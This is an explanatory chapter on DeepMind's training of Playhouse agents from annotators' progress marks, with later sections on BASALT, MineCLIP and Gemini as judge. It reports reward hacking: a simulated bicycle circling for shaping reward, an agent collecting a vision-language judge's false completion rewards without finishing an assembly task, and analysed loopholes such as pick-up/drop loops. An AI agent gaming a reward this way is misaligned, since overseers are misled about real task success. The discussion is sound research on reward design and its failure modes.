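The BASALT teams that trained on human preferences showed people two videos and asked which was better. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team instead had annotators mark moments of progress or regression in single recordings from the Playhouse. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the team turned these marks into a reward and used it to improve an agent that had learned by imitation.

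### Why the team did not compare whole episodes

A BASALT judge could compare two recordings because both agents had the same task and started in the same place. Two free sessions in the Playhouse differ in their rooms, objects, requests and conversation. In one session, the agent might put a tissue roll in the bathtub but miscount the candles. In another, it might answer three easy questions correctly. A person comparing the two would largely be judging how hard the requests were.

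Developers of language models avoid this problem by giving a model the same text twice and asking people to compare the two answers. The equivalent in the Playhouse would be to restore the same house, repeat the same instruction and let the agent try twice. DeepMind's simulator could do this, but the team wanted a method that would also work for robots, and with a robot somebody would have to put everything back by hand. Even in a simulator, two long conversations are no longer comparable after a minute or two. If the agent brings the wrong cup in one attempt, the setter will correct it, but if it brings the right cup in the other, the setter will move on to a new request.

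DeepMind later used comparisons of this kind for shorter tasks. According to *SIMA 2*, people watched two attempts at the same instruction, mostly from saved points in a game, and chose the more successful one. Each attempt involved a single instruction, so there was no conversation that could differ between the two.

People could also score each piece of behaviour, but they would have to agree on a scale, and researchers would have to decide what the scores mean. Earlier projects treated the scores as the reward itself, as an estimate of all future reward, or as a measure of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

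Each mark is either positive or negative, so no scale is needed. DeepMind treated each mark as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same session, so both moments involve the same house and people. The team called these judgements "inter-temporal", after the economics term for choices between outcomes at different times.

Marks also provide more judgements for the same amount of video. A person comparing two five-minute sessions has ten minutes of video to watch and gives one answer. Annotators made about 14 marks in a single five-minute session, which is about 28 times as many judgements per minute of video.

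### The recordings and the marks

The team collected marks on three kinds of session. In some, both players were people, and these sessions mostly show long stretches of good behaviour. In others, a person gave instructions to an agent trained by imitation. The rest added a second person, who watched the agent's view, took over when the agent clearly failed, finished the task and then handed control back. These sessions show mistakes followed by corrections, so annotators could mark both.

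Setters who played with agents received one of 25 general prompts, such as to ask the other player to lift something or to count something. One of ten modifiers added a condition, such as to refer to objects by colour or to use a word like "behind". That makes 250 combinations if every prompt could go with every modifier.

Annotators saw the solver's view and the conversation. Their instructions were to mark clear mistakes and anything irrelevant to the request as negative. If the request was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, for example, they gave positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing it on the shelf, and negative marks for picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking things over.

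Annotators also marked everything the solver typed, giving positive marks to correct answers and relevant questions. For example, if the setter asked for the ball, asking whether this meant the white one or the red one counted as progress.

The 5.1 million marks cover 364,690 episodes. Most episodes had only one annotator (the average was 1.2), so usually nobody else could correct a missed mark.

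### The inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model

The reward model is a network that takes in everything the solver has seen and read up to a given moment and outputs one number, the utility $U$. A high utility should mean that the solver has made a lot of progress. To train the network, the team used pairs of moments from the same episode. If people prefer moment $a$ to moment $b$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(U(x_{\le a}) - U(x_{\le b})\big),$$

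where $x_{\le a}$ is everything observed up to moment $a$ and σ is the logistic function. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with two moments in place of two clips.

The formula above follows the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text has no minus sign and subtracts the utilities in the opposite order. Minimising that equation would still raise the utility of the preferred moment, but the largest updates would come from pairs the model already ordered correctly, and pairs it had badly wrong would have almost no effect.

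The marks between two moments determine how the training algorithm uses the pair:

| Marks between the two moments | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Only positive | The later moment is preferred |
| Only negative | The earlier moment is preferred |
| Both kinds | The pair is left out |
| None | The loss is $C$ times the squared difference between the utilities |

The last rule keeps the utility roughly constant while nothing important happens, but it also affects how much the utility changes when something does. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the training data contain only pairs on either side of a pick-up. If annotators mark the pick-up as positive 90 per cent of the time and otherwise miss it, the loss is lowest when the utility rises by about 1.1. If they mark it only half the time, the loss is lowest when the utility rises by 0.2. The size of a step in utility therefore depends partly on how consistently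 people notice an event, which isn't the same as how important it is.

In the team's own example, the setter asked the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. Suppose the agent picks the roll up, drops it on the floor, picks it up again and places it in the bathtub, and an annotator marks all four events. The start and the moments after each event form ten pairs. Training leaves out five of these because they have marks of both kinds in between. Of the other five, four compare the moments before and after a single event, and one compares the moment after the drop with the end.

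None of the remaining pairs compares the end of the episode with the start. Utilities of 0, 2, −5, −3 and −1 would satisfy all five pairs, even though the final utility, with the roll in the bathtub, is lower than the starting one. The model has to learn that the end is better from other episodes, such as one in which an agent carries a roll to the bathtub without dropping it, so that only positive marks lie between the start and the end. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related weakness, which is that errors can add up when a model infers progress from a chain of local comparisons.

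### Other training signals for the reward model

The reward model had the same architecture as the agent, with one extra output for the utility. It started from the weights of an agent trained by imitation, so it already had some ability to recognise objects and relate them to words. The team trained it on three equally weighted losses: one for the marks, one for behavioural cloning of human players, and one for matching pictures with text, a task MIA had also learned. The team found that the last two losses improved the reward model.

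A reward model also has to take the instruction into account. Picking up an object is often progress, so a network could do fairly well by rewarding any pick-up. To prevent this, the team created artificial mistakes in a third of the episodes. In some, the software replaced the setter's instruction with one from another episode, so that a solver asked to count the bananas might be seen placing a tissue roll in the bathtub. In others, it replaced what the solver had said with a line from elsewhere. A few of the swaps must have failed to create a mistake, since a random instruction will sometimes fit what the solver did, but DeepMind reports that almost all of the swapped instructions were inconsistent with the behaviour.

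Robotics researchers still use mismatched instructions in this way. Zhang and colleagues describe them as both training examples and a test, because a reward can rise smoothly through a recording even if the instruction has no effect on the model's output.

In one example DeepMind published, a setter asked for a row of yellow fruit, and the finished model gave a positive reward when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and a negative one when it grabbed a red one. The team also replaced the agent's correct answers in a recorded conversation with wrong ones. The model gave the wrong answers negative rewards, with smaller penalties for plausible mistakes than for nonsense.

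The team compared this approach with a simpler one, in which a network predicted at each step whether an annotator would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and the predicted mark served as the reward. An agent trained this way did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than one trained on utilities. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the simpler network had to predict exactly when a person would click, which depends on reaction time and on where the person stopped the video. The utility model only has to order two moments correctly, so a click that comes half a second late affects few pairs.

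### Marks or elapsed time

Collecting five million marks is expensive, and many later projects avoid it by treating time as a measure of progress. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, assigns frame $t$ of an expert's recording a progress value of $t/T$, where $T$ is the recording's length. It combines these values with comparisons between whole recordings. NotYourRL had made a similar assumption in BASALT when its program labelled later clips as better than earlier ones.

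Suppose a one-minute recording shows a person searching for a tissue roll for 40 seconds and then putting it in the bathtub. With labels based on time, progress reaches 0.67 before the person touches the roll. With marks, the utility should stay about the same during the search, unless annotators marked part of it, and rise when the person picks up the roll. Annotators can also mark setbacks. Zhang and colleagues list uneven progress as an unsolved problem for methods that learn from time, since those methods favor estimates that rise smoothly even during a long wait.

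Time labels can be made without anyone watching the videos, although some checking may still be necessary. *Robometer* found that people sometimes kept recording after the task was complete, so it looked at ten recordings from each source to find out when the task ended.

### Why repeated pick-ups earn nothing

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility,

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t}).$$

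Subtraction removes the overall level of the utilities, which comparisons don't determine. An agent that does nothing therefore gets a reward close to zero, instead of a constant reward for staying in the episode.

The table shows the rewards for the tissue roll with invented utilities:

| Event | Utility afterwards | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 0 |
| Picks up the roll | 2 | +2 | 2 |
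| Drops it | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Picks it up again | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| Places it in the bathtub | 5 | +3 | 5 |

The total equals the final utility minus the first, because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})\big) = U(x_{\le T}) - U(x_{\le 0}).$$

DeepMind chose the reward so that the agent would maximise this overall change. It follows from the formula that an agent can't earn any reward by repeatedly picking up the roll and dropping it, as long as the utility returns to 0 each time. DeepMind did not report an experiment on this.

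The penalty for dropping the roll is essential. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away. The bicycle learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

The argument also assumes that the utility is the same after the second drop as after the first, which isn't certain because the network receives the whole history of the episode. If annotators marked every pick-up but often missed the drops, the network might learn to raise the utility a little with each pick-up. The agent would then gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the object.

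### The effect of discounting

The sum above weights early and late rewards equally, but DeepMind trained the agent with a discount factor γ of 0.96, so a reward 25 steps away counts for 36 per cent of its value. If the agent drops the roll ten steps after picking it up, the penalty is worth less than the original reward, and the agent still makes a small net gain.

To see whether this makes the loop attractive, suppose the agent switches between picking up and dropping the roll every ten steps forever. Measured from the first pick-up, its discounted total is

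$$2 - 2\gamma^{10} + 2\gamma^{20} - \dots = \frac{2}{1 + \gamma^{10}} \approx 1.2.$$

If the agent keeps holding the roll, its total is 2. If it puts the roll in the bathtub after ten steps, its total is $2 + 3\gamma^{10}$, or about 4. The loop is therefore better than doing nothing but worse than holding on to the roll, and much worse than finishing the task.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Each reward can be split into two parts, using an identity that also appears in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026):

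$$U_{t+1} - U_t = \big(\gamma U_{t+1} - U_t\big) + (1-\gamma)\,U_{t+1},$$

where $U_t$ is short for $U(x_{\le t})$. The discounted sum of the first part is $\gamma^T U_T - U_0$. In a long episode, $\gamma^T$ is almost zero, so this sum is nearly the same whatever the agent does. The second part pays the agent 4 per cent of its current utility at every step. To maximise its total, the agent has to reach a high utility quickly and stay there, and a loop that keeps returning to a low utility can't be the best way to do that.

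The first part is a well-known tool in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding such a term to an existing reward doesn't change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this guarantee requires the function $U$ to stay the same during training. *Event2Reward* (2026), a method for robots, trains a progress model on annotated events, much as DeepMind did. It then adds this term, the discounted change in predicted progress, to a separate reward for completing the task.

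The Playhouse had no separate reward. If DeepMind had used only the discounted difference, every policy would have earned almost the same total in a long episode, leaving the agent very little to learn from. The plain difference works because of the 4 per cent it adds at each step.

### Practice with replayed setters

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people could supervise live, so the team used setter replay, as in the Playroom. In setter replay, the agent responds to a recording of a setter, and the reward model scores each step.

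As in the STS, the recorded setter can't answer questions, but the reward model learned from annotators to count relevant questions as progress, so an agent could earn a reward for a question that doesn't help it. The agent also practises only on requests that people have already made. DeepMind tried artificial setters instead, but they did not lead to better agents.

The agent in these experiments began as a copy of the cloned agent and continued to learn from human recordings while it practised. Each update used 96 short sequences from recordings of people and 96 from the agent's own practice. The human sequences trained the agent to imitate people and to match pictures with text, and the practice sequences trained it to increase the reward.

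Continued imitation kept DeepMind's agent close to human behaviour, as the KL penalty was meant to do in OpenAI's VPT experiments. DeepMind needed a KL penalty only for the part of the policy that decides when to speak, and gave that penalty a weight of 0.001.

For movement, the reinforcement learning loss had a weight of 0.5 and the cloning loss a weight of 1. For language, these weights were 0.1 and 5. Relative to cloning, reinforcement learning counted 25 times as much for movement as for language. This may partly explain why the agent improved more at carrying out instructions than at answering questions, though the team may have chosen a low weight for language because a higher one did not help.

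### Results on the probe tasks and the STS

The predicted reward rose steadily during training, by similar amounts on requests the agent had practised and on ones it had not. The agent had therefore not just memorised particular episodes. It could still have learned to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which scored both sets of requests and would make the same mistakes on both.

The other tests did not use the reward model. On the scripted "Position" task, the agent's success rate was about double the cloned agent's. The team also continued to train the cloned agent with imitation alone, and it did not improve further, so longer training does not explain the difference.

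On the challenging STS scenarios, people rated the agent trained on marks significantly higher than the cloned agent. It also beat a cloned agent more than twice its size, so in this work adding a learned reward helped more than doubling the size of the network.

The agent was also faster. Discounting encourages speed because the same rise in utility counts for more if it comes earlier. An agent trained by imitation is instead encouraged to reproduce human pauses and detours, and DeepMind's summary notes that such agents do not reliably take shortcuts.

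The team trained agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. Larger agents did better, and at every size the agent trained on marks beat the cloned one. The team enlarged the reward model along with the agent, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from a more capable policy and how much from more accurate rewards.

### Results with live players

In live sessions, people judged that the agent succeeded in 89 per cent of interactions. The paper describes this as 93 per cent of the human rate in some places and 92 per cent in others. Either figure implies that human players succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. The agent therefore failed roughly three times as often as people did, in 11 per cent of interactions compared with about 4 per cent.

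The cloned agent did significantly worse in the same tests. A year earlier, MIA had succeeded in just over 70 per cent of live interactions. This gives only a rough idea of the improvement, because the requests in the two studies may have differed in difficulty.

Some of the agents' abilities surprised the researchers. DeepMind reports that agents could build a row of objects in two alternating colours, or fetch an object similar to one the player was holding, although nobody had programmed a reward for either request.

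These comparisons support learning from human judgements better than the BASALT results do. The agents had the same architecture and learned from the same human demonstrations, and the people who judged the outcome had no part in the reward model's predictions. But the team did not test each component of the method separately, so the paper doesn't show, for example, how the agent would have done without the swapped instructions or with a tenth of the marks.

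### Two rounds of tower building

A reward model is most reliable for behaviour like that in its training data, so the team also tested whether they could collect new marks as the agent improved. They limited the test to requests to build a tower, but setters still decided what to build it from and where.

In the first round, people played 55,000 episodes in which they asked the cloned agent to build towers. Annotators marked the recordings, the team trained a reward model on the marks, and the agent practised with that reward. In the second round, people played another 66,000 episodes with the improved agent. The team trained a new reward model on the marks from both rounds and used it to train a new agent, again starting from the cloned agent.

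People judged all the agents on a test suite made for this task. DeepMind gives these success rates:

| Player | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% |
| Agent after round 1 | 57% |
| Agent after round 2 | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The 15-point gain in the second round could have two causes. The new recordings showed a better agent, which presumably got further with its towers and gave annotators more of the later stages to mark, and the second reward model had more than twice as much data. To separate these causes, the team would have had to collect the additional 66,000 episodes with the original cloned agent and train another agent on those. The gain did not come from training one agent for longer, because both improved agents started from the same weights.

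The human score is fairly easy to beat, since some of the human failures in DeepMind's earlier tests came from players who did not try. The second agent built towers more successfully than the average participant, but may not have been better than a careful player.

The two rounds also took a lot of human time for a single kind of task. If each episode lasted the usual five minutes, people spent about 10,000 hours playing, and annotators then had to mark the recordings. The team also tried a question-answering task in which the agent had to name objects. The paper gives no scores for this task, but mentions it in connection with the generally smaller gains on questions.

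## Where human feedback falls short on long tasks

On longer tasks, people need more time to give feedback, and the feedback is more likely to miss what matters. DeepMind collected and annotated 121,000 episodes just to train agents to build towers, a third as many as it annotated for its main reward model, which covered requests of all kinds. A Minecraft house takes longer to build than a tower.

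### Behaviour that nobody has judged

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind calls reward models like its own "local", meaning that they give useful scores only for behaviour close to that of the agents people have watched. This is less of a problem for photograph labels, which researchers can collect once and use to train many different networks. The marks people make on a recording also remain correct, but an agent in training soon does things that none of the recordings show.

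Reward models are more likely to face unfamiliar behavior on long tasks. Suppose an agent trained to imitate people always builds one wall of a house and then wanders off. Annotators can mark its good and bad walls, but they never see it build a roof. If reinforcement learning then gets the agent as far as the roof, the reward model has to score work that annotators never judged. Recordings of people help, since they show finished roofs. But people rarely leave a roof floating beside the house, so the reward model has few bad roofs to learn from and may score one too highly.

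The best remedy is to collect new marks as the agent improves. This worked in both rounds of tower building, but DeepMind tested it at length only on that task. The team did not determine how much data each round needs or how best to alternate between training and collection. A long task may need more rounds, because each round might get the agent only to the next stage. If building a house took five rounds of 60,000 episodes, with each episode as long as an average human attempt, the recordings would total about 33,000 hours.

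Researchers can also keep the agent close to behaviour that people have judged. A KL penalty does this, but if the reference policy never finishes a house, the penalty discourages the agent from finishing one. DeepMind's agent continues to imitate human recordings, which is less restrictive because people do finish their houses.

### Steps that look like mistakes

DeepMind also worried that annotators' marks could make an agent short-sighted. Annotators may focus on immediately visible progress, and the agent may then avoid a step that is often marked as a mistake, even when the task requires it. The team raised this as a possible limitation but did not measure it.

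Suppose an agent building a village house has put a wall where the door should go. It has to break the wall, which the competition's instructions allow for misplaced blocks, then rebuild it elsewhere and add a roof. But breaking a wall is usually a mistake, so the reward model has learned to lower the utility, its estimate of progress, when a wall comes down. The utility might be 6 now, 4 after the agent breaks the wall and 9 when the house is finished.

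The agent's reward is the change in utility, so it loses 2 points and later gains 5. If the gain comes $n$ steps after the loss, the repair is worthwhile only if

$$5\gamma^n > 2.$$

With DeepMind's discount factor γ of 0.96, the agent has at most 22 steps to finish the house, or about six seconds if a step is one of the agent's 3.75 observations per second. With the 0.999 used in OpenAI's VPT experiments, it has 915. In this example the reward model correctly ranks the finished house highest, so the agent's short-sightedness comes entirely from the discounting.

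The marks can make things worse because DeepMind's method treats every mark as equally important. Suppose an annotator marks three moments of the demolition as negative and only the finished house as positive, and each mark changes the utility by one point. The repair then lowers the utility by 2 points overall, so even an agent that doesn't discount the future will leave the wall where it is. The training procedure would not correct this by comparing the house before and after the repair, because it leaves out pairs of moments that have both positive and negative marks between them.

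The best reply to this worry is that people can recognise a repair. Annotators judged progress towards the request, so one who saw that the wall blocked the door could mark its removal as positive. They had repairs to mark because some of DeepMind's recordings showed a person taking over from the agent and correcting its mistakes. The risk remains when the annotator, who sees only what the agent sees, doesn't notice that the wall is in the wrong place. The reward model may also fail to distinguish a repair from damage.

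DeepMind suggests collecting judgements of long interactions as a whole. A verdict on the finished house would count the repair correctly, but an annotator would give one verdict instead of the 14 or so marks they make now. Researchers could combine the two, using verdicts to set the value of the end result and marks to guide the agent towards it.

Researchers could use the Standardised Test Suite to measure how serious the problem is, by starting agents from recordings in which a tower already has the wrong object at its base and counting how often they remove it. If the agent trained on marks removed it less often than the cloned agent, the marks would be the likely cause.

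### Conversations with a recording

Many long tasks involve conversation. Someone building a house for another person might ask which wood to use, or hear that the walls are too low and raise them. DeepMind's agents practised with recordings of setters, which can't respond. The recorded instructions also follow the original solver's pace. If the setter says "now put the duck on top" after 40 seconds, an agent that needs 60 seconds to build the tower gets the instruction too early.

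DeepMind's agent improved less at language than at movement. The low weight on language in training is more likely to be the main reason than replay is, because answering a question like "what colour is the duck?" takes a single turn and the setter doesn't have to respond. The team thought that methods from text-only dialogue agents might help.

Using a live model as setter would remove the limits of replay. DeepMind's artificial setters of 2022 did not lead to better agents, but *SIMA 2* describes a more capable setter, Gemini, which watches the game as it runs and changes the task in response to what the agent does. The SIMA 2 agent can also ask the user to clarify an unclear request. But the experiments with Gemini as setter tested whether the agent learned new skills in the game, not whether it got better at conversation.

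### The village house

The BASALT organisers meant the village house to be their hardest task, and Shah and colleagues concluded that teams made little progress on it in 2021. In 2022, GoUp scored well above the other ten teams that Milani and colleagues list because it used a script to build the house. Those ten teams scored between −0.52 and 0.04.

The learning agents may have done badly because human feedback failed to teach them what to build, or because they lacked the skill to build it. The competitions provide little evidence about the feedback, because few teams used comparisons and the rules left little time to collect them. In a quarter of the ten hours allowed, a person could watch only 11 pairs of house recordings in full, if each recording were as long as an average human attempt.

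Milani and colleagues observed that the 2022 agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently, which is further evidence that the agents lacked skill. An agent that can't reliably place blocks fails before the style of the village matters.

Later results also show that knowing what to do isn't enough. A model that hasn't been trained on recordings of play might be able to say what is wrong with a house but still be unable to build one. When the SIMA 2 team gave its tasks to Gemini Pro without this training, the model succeeded only 7 per cent of the time, even after considerable work on the prompts.

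GoUp's lead shows that an agent with the same controls and time limit could build a much better house than GoUp's rivals did. It doesn't settle the question, because GoUp's script contained both the plan of the house and the movements needed to build it.

Two experiments could test whether the earlier agents failed because they lacked skill or because the feedback didn't help. In one, researchers would give learning agents GoUp's scripts for pillars, walls and doors as ready-made actions, then train one agent by cloning alone and another by cloning and human comparisons. Both agents could then build, so any difference would come from choices such as the site and the materials. If the second agent built better houses, the feedback would be working, and the earlier failures probably came from a lack of skill.

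In the other experiment, the agent would use the ordinary keyboard and mouse, and a program would reward it for copying a fixed blueprint about the size of a village house. Because the program would define the goal exactly, the researchers could not blame human feedback if the agent still failed.

### MineCLIP and rewards from online videos

People can't watch every attempt an agent makes in training, so researchers have looked for models that can judge attempts for them. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built MineCLIP, an early model of this kind for Minecraft. They collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos and took 640,000 clips of 16 seconds from them, each with the words spoken at the time. MineCLIP learned to score how well a clip matches a text, much as DeepMind's MIA had learned to match pictures with instructions.

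During reinforcement learning, MineCLIP scores how well the agent's latest 16 frames match an instruction, such as to shear a sheep. The agent receives this score as its reward, so nobody has to demonstrate the task or judge the agent.

Fan and colleagues first tested MineCLIP on eight tasks with animals and monsters, where a program could check the result. Agents trained with MineCLIP succeeded 37 per cent of the time on average. Agents with hand-written rewards for progress succeeded 45 per cent of the time, and agents rewarded only for final success did so 7 per cent of the time. The MineCLIP agents also received the reward for final success, so adding MineCLIP to that reward raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points.

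The researchers found no significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards. But eight tasks are too few to show that the two are equally good, and the results varied widely from task to task. The MineCLIP agent succeeded 84 per cent of the time at hunting cows, compared with 48 per cent for the agent with the hand-written reward. At shearing sheep, the figures were 12 and 52 per cent.

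Another experiment shows how much the agent's existing skill matters. An agent that had already trained on 12 tasks learned to hunt pigs with MineCLIP's reward and succeeded 46 per cent of the time. An agent that started from scratch never succeeded, even with the same reward and the same amount of practice. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reward, just as the poor houses in BASALT are weak evidence about the quality of human feedback.

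On four other tasks, MineCLIP was the only source of reward: finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. The agents succeeded in between 33 and 98 per cent of attempts, but success was also measured with MineCLIP. To check this measure, people put together 100 successful and 100 failed recordings for each task, and MineCLIP's labels matched theirs almost perfectly. This is good evidence that MineCLIP can classify ordinary recordings, but weaker evidence that it can correctly judge agents trained to raise its score.

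These tasks are also much simpler than building a house. At 20 frames a second, 16 frames cover less than a second of play. MineCLIP might recognise a wall in front of the agent, but it can't detect whether the agent has built a door on the other side.

Other researchers soon tried to improve the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) reports a more effective training signal from a cleaner set of videos and a different way of matching them with text. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) changed how MineCLIP's score becomes a reward. If $\bar{s}$ is the average score over the last 50 steps, the agent receives

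$$0.005 \times \max(0,\ \bar{s} - 21),$$

but only when the score reaches a new high for the episode. It also receives 1 point for obtaining the item it was asked for. The agent therefore can't keep earning rewards by staring at the same sheep.

Taken literally, this rule can give more reward for the same rise in score when the rise happens in smaller steps. If the score rises from 21 to 30 in steps of 1, the agent receives 0.23 points in total. In steps of 0.1, it receives 2.05 points, which is more than the item is worth. DeepMind's reward for the Playhouse avoids this because it is based on the change in utility, so a slow rise and a fast one give the same total before discounting.

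This loophole follows from the formula, and the researchers did not report an agent that used it.

### Gemini as judge and task setter

Gemini can judge a recording of a whole attempt, not just the last few frames. But the fixed tasks that SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, the Viking game, were short, such as picking up sticks, putting out a campfire or opening a menu.

In a second experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks and gave the agent more practice at skills with low scores. The agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu at first but learned to use it this way. But if Gemini wrongly scores a skill as mastered, it rewards the agent for doing it badly and also moves on to other tasks.

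The team also trained SIMA 2 in worlds from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates realistic scenes a player can move through. The agent practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team then tested it in natural ones. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by at least 25 points out of 100, and on most of the new tasks. The gains on new tasks show that the agent had not just memorised particular streets, though mistakes by Gemini could have raised both sets of scores.

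None of these tasks was as long as building a house in Minecraft. The closest was building a shelter in ASKA, which the agent did with a person telling it what to do. The team acknowledges that SIMA 2 still struggles with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether the goal has been reached. It also has a short memory, because a longer one would slow down its reactions.

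### When the judge is wrong

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent exploiting a reward of this kind, though not in an open-ended game. A vision-language model evaluated at each point whether the agent had completed an assembly task called Assemble-Nut, and it often marked the task complete too early. As training went on, the agent collected more and more of this reward but never completed the task.

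Such mistakes matter most when the agent rarely succeeds, as on long tasks. Suppose a judge recognises every real success but also passes a fraction $f$ of the failures. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the share of rewarded attempts that are real successes is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

If the judge rewards 5 per cent of failures ($f = 0.05$), an agent that succeeds half the time gets 95 per cent of its rewards for real successes. For an agent that succeeds once in 100 attempts, the share is 17 per cent, so training mostly reinforces failures. A judge good enough for picking up sticks may therefore be useless for building a house, even if its error rate is the same.

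*From Demonstrations to Rewards* proposes using demonstrations to improve the judge's prompt. The SIMA 2 team similarly adjusted Gemini's scoring guide to match people's preferences. Both methods use a small amount of human feedback to correct the judge, instead of asking people to judge the agent throughout training.

*VLM-AR3L* (2026) combines absolute and relative rewards from vision-language models, weighting them equally by default. In tests that included Minecraft, the best model for judging the agent depended on the task. Phi-3.5 was strong at interpreting Minecraft scenes, while MiniCPM-o 2.6 was competitive on more structured tasks, such as opening a drawer. Good results with a judge in one world are therefore limited evidence that it will work in another. The paper also warns that an agent can pick up its judge's biases.

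People can check for exploitation without watching every attempt, by reviewing a random sample of the attempts that the model scored as successes and counting the failures. If they found none in 100, they could be 95 per cent confident that at most 3 per cent of the rewarded attempts were failures. They would have to repeat the check after each round of training, because the agent might learn to exploit the model's weaknesses only later.
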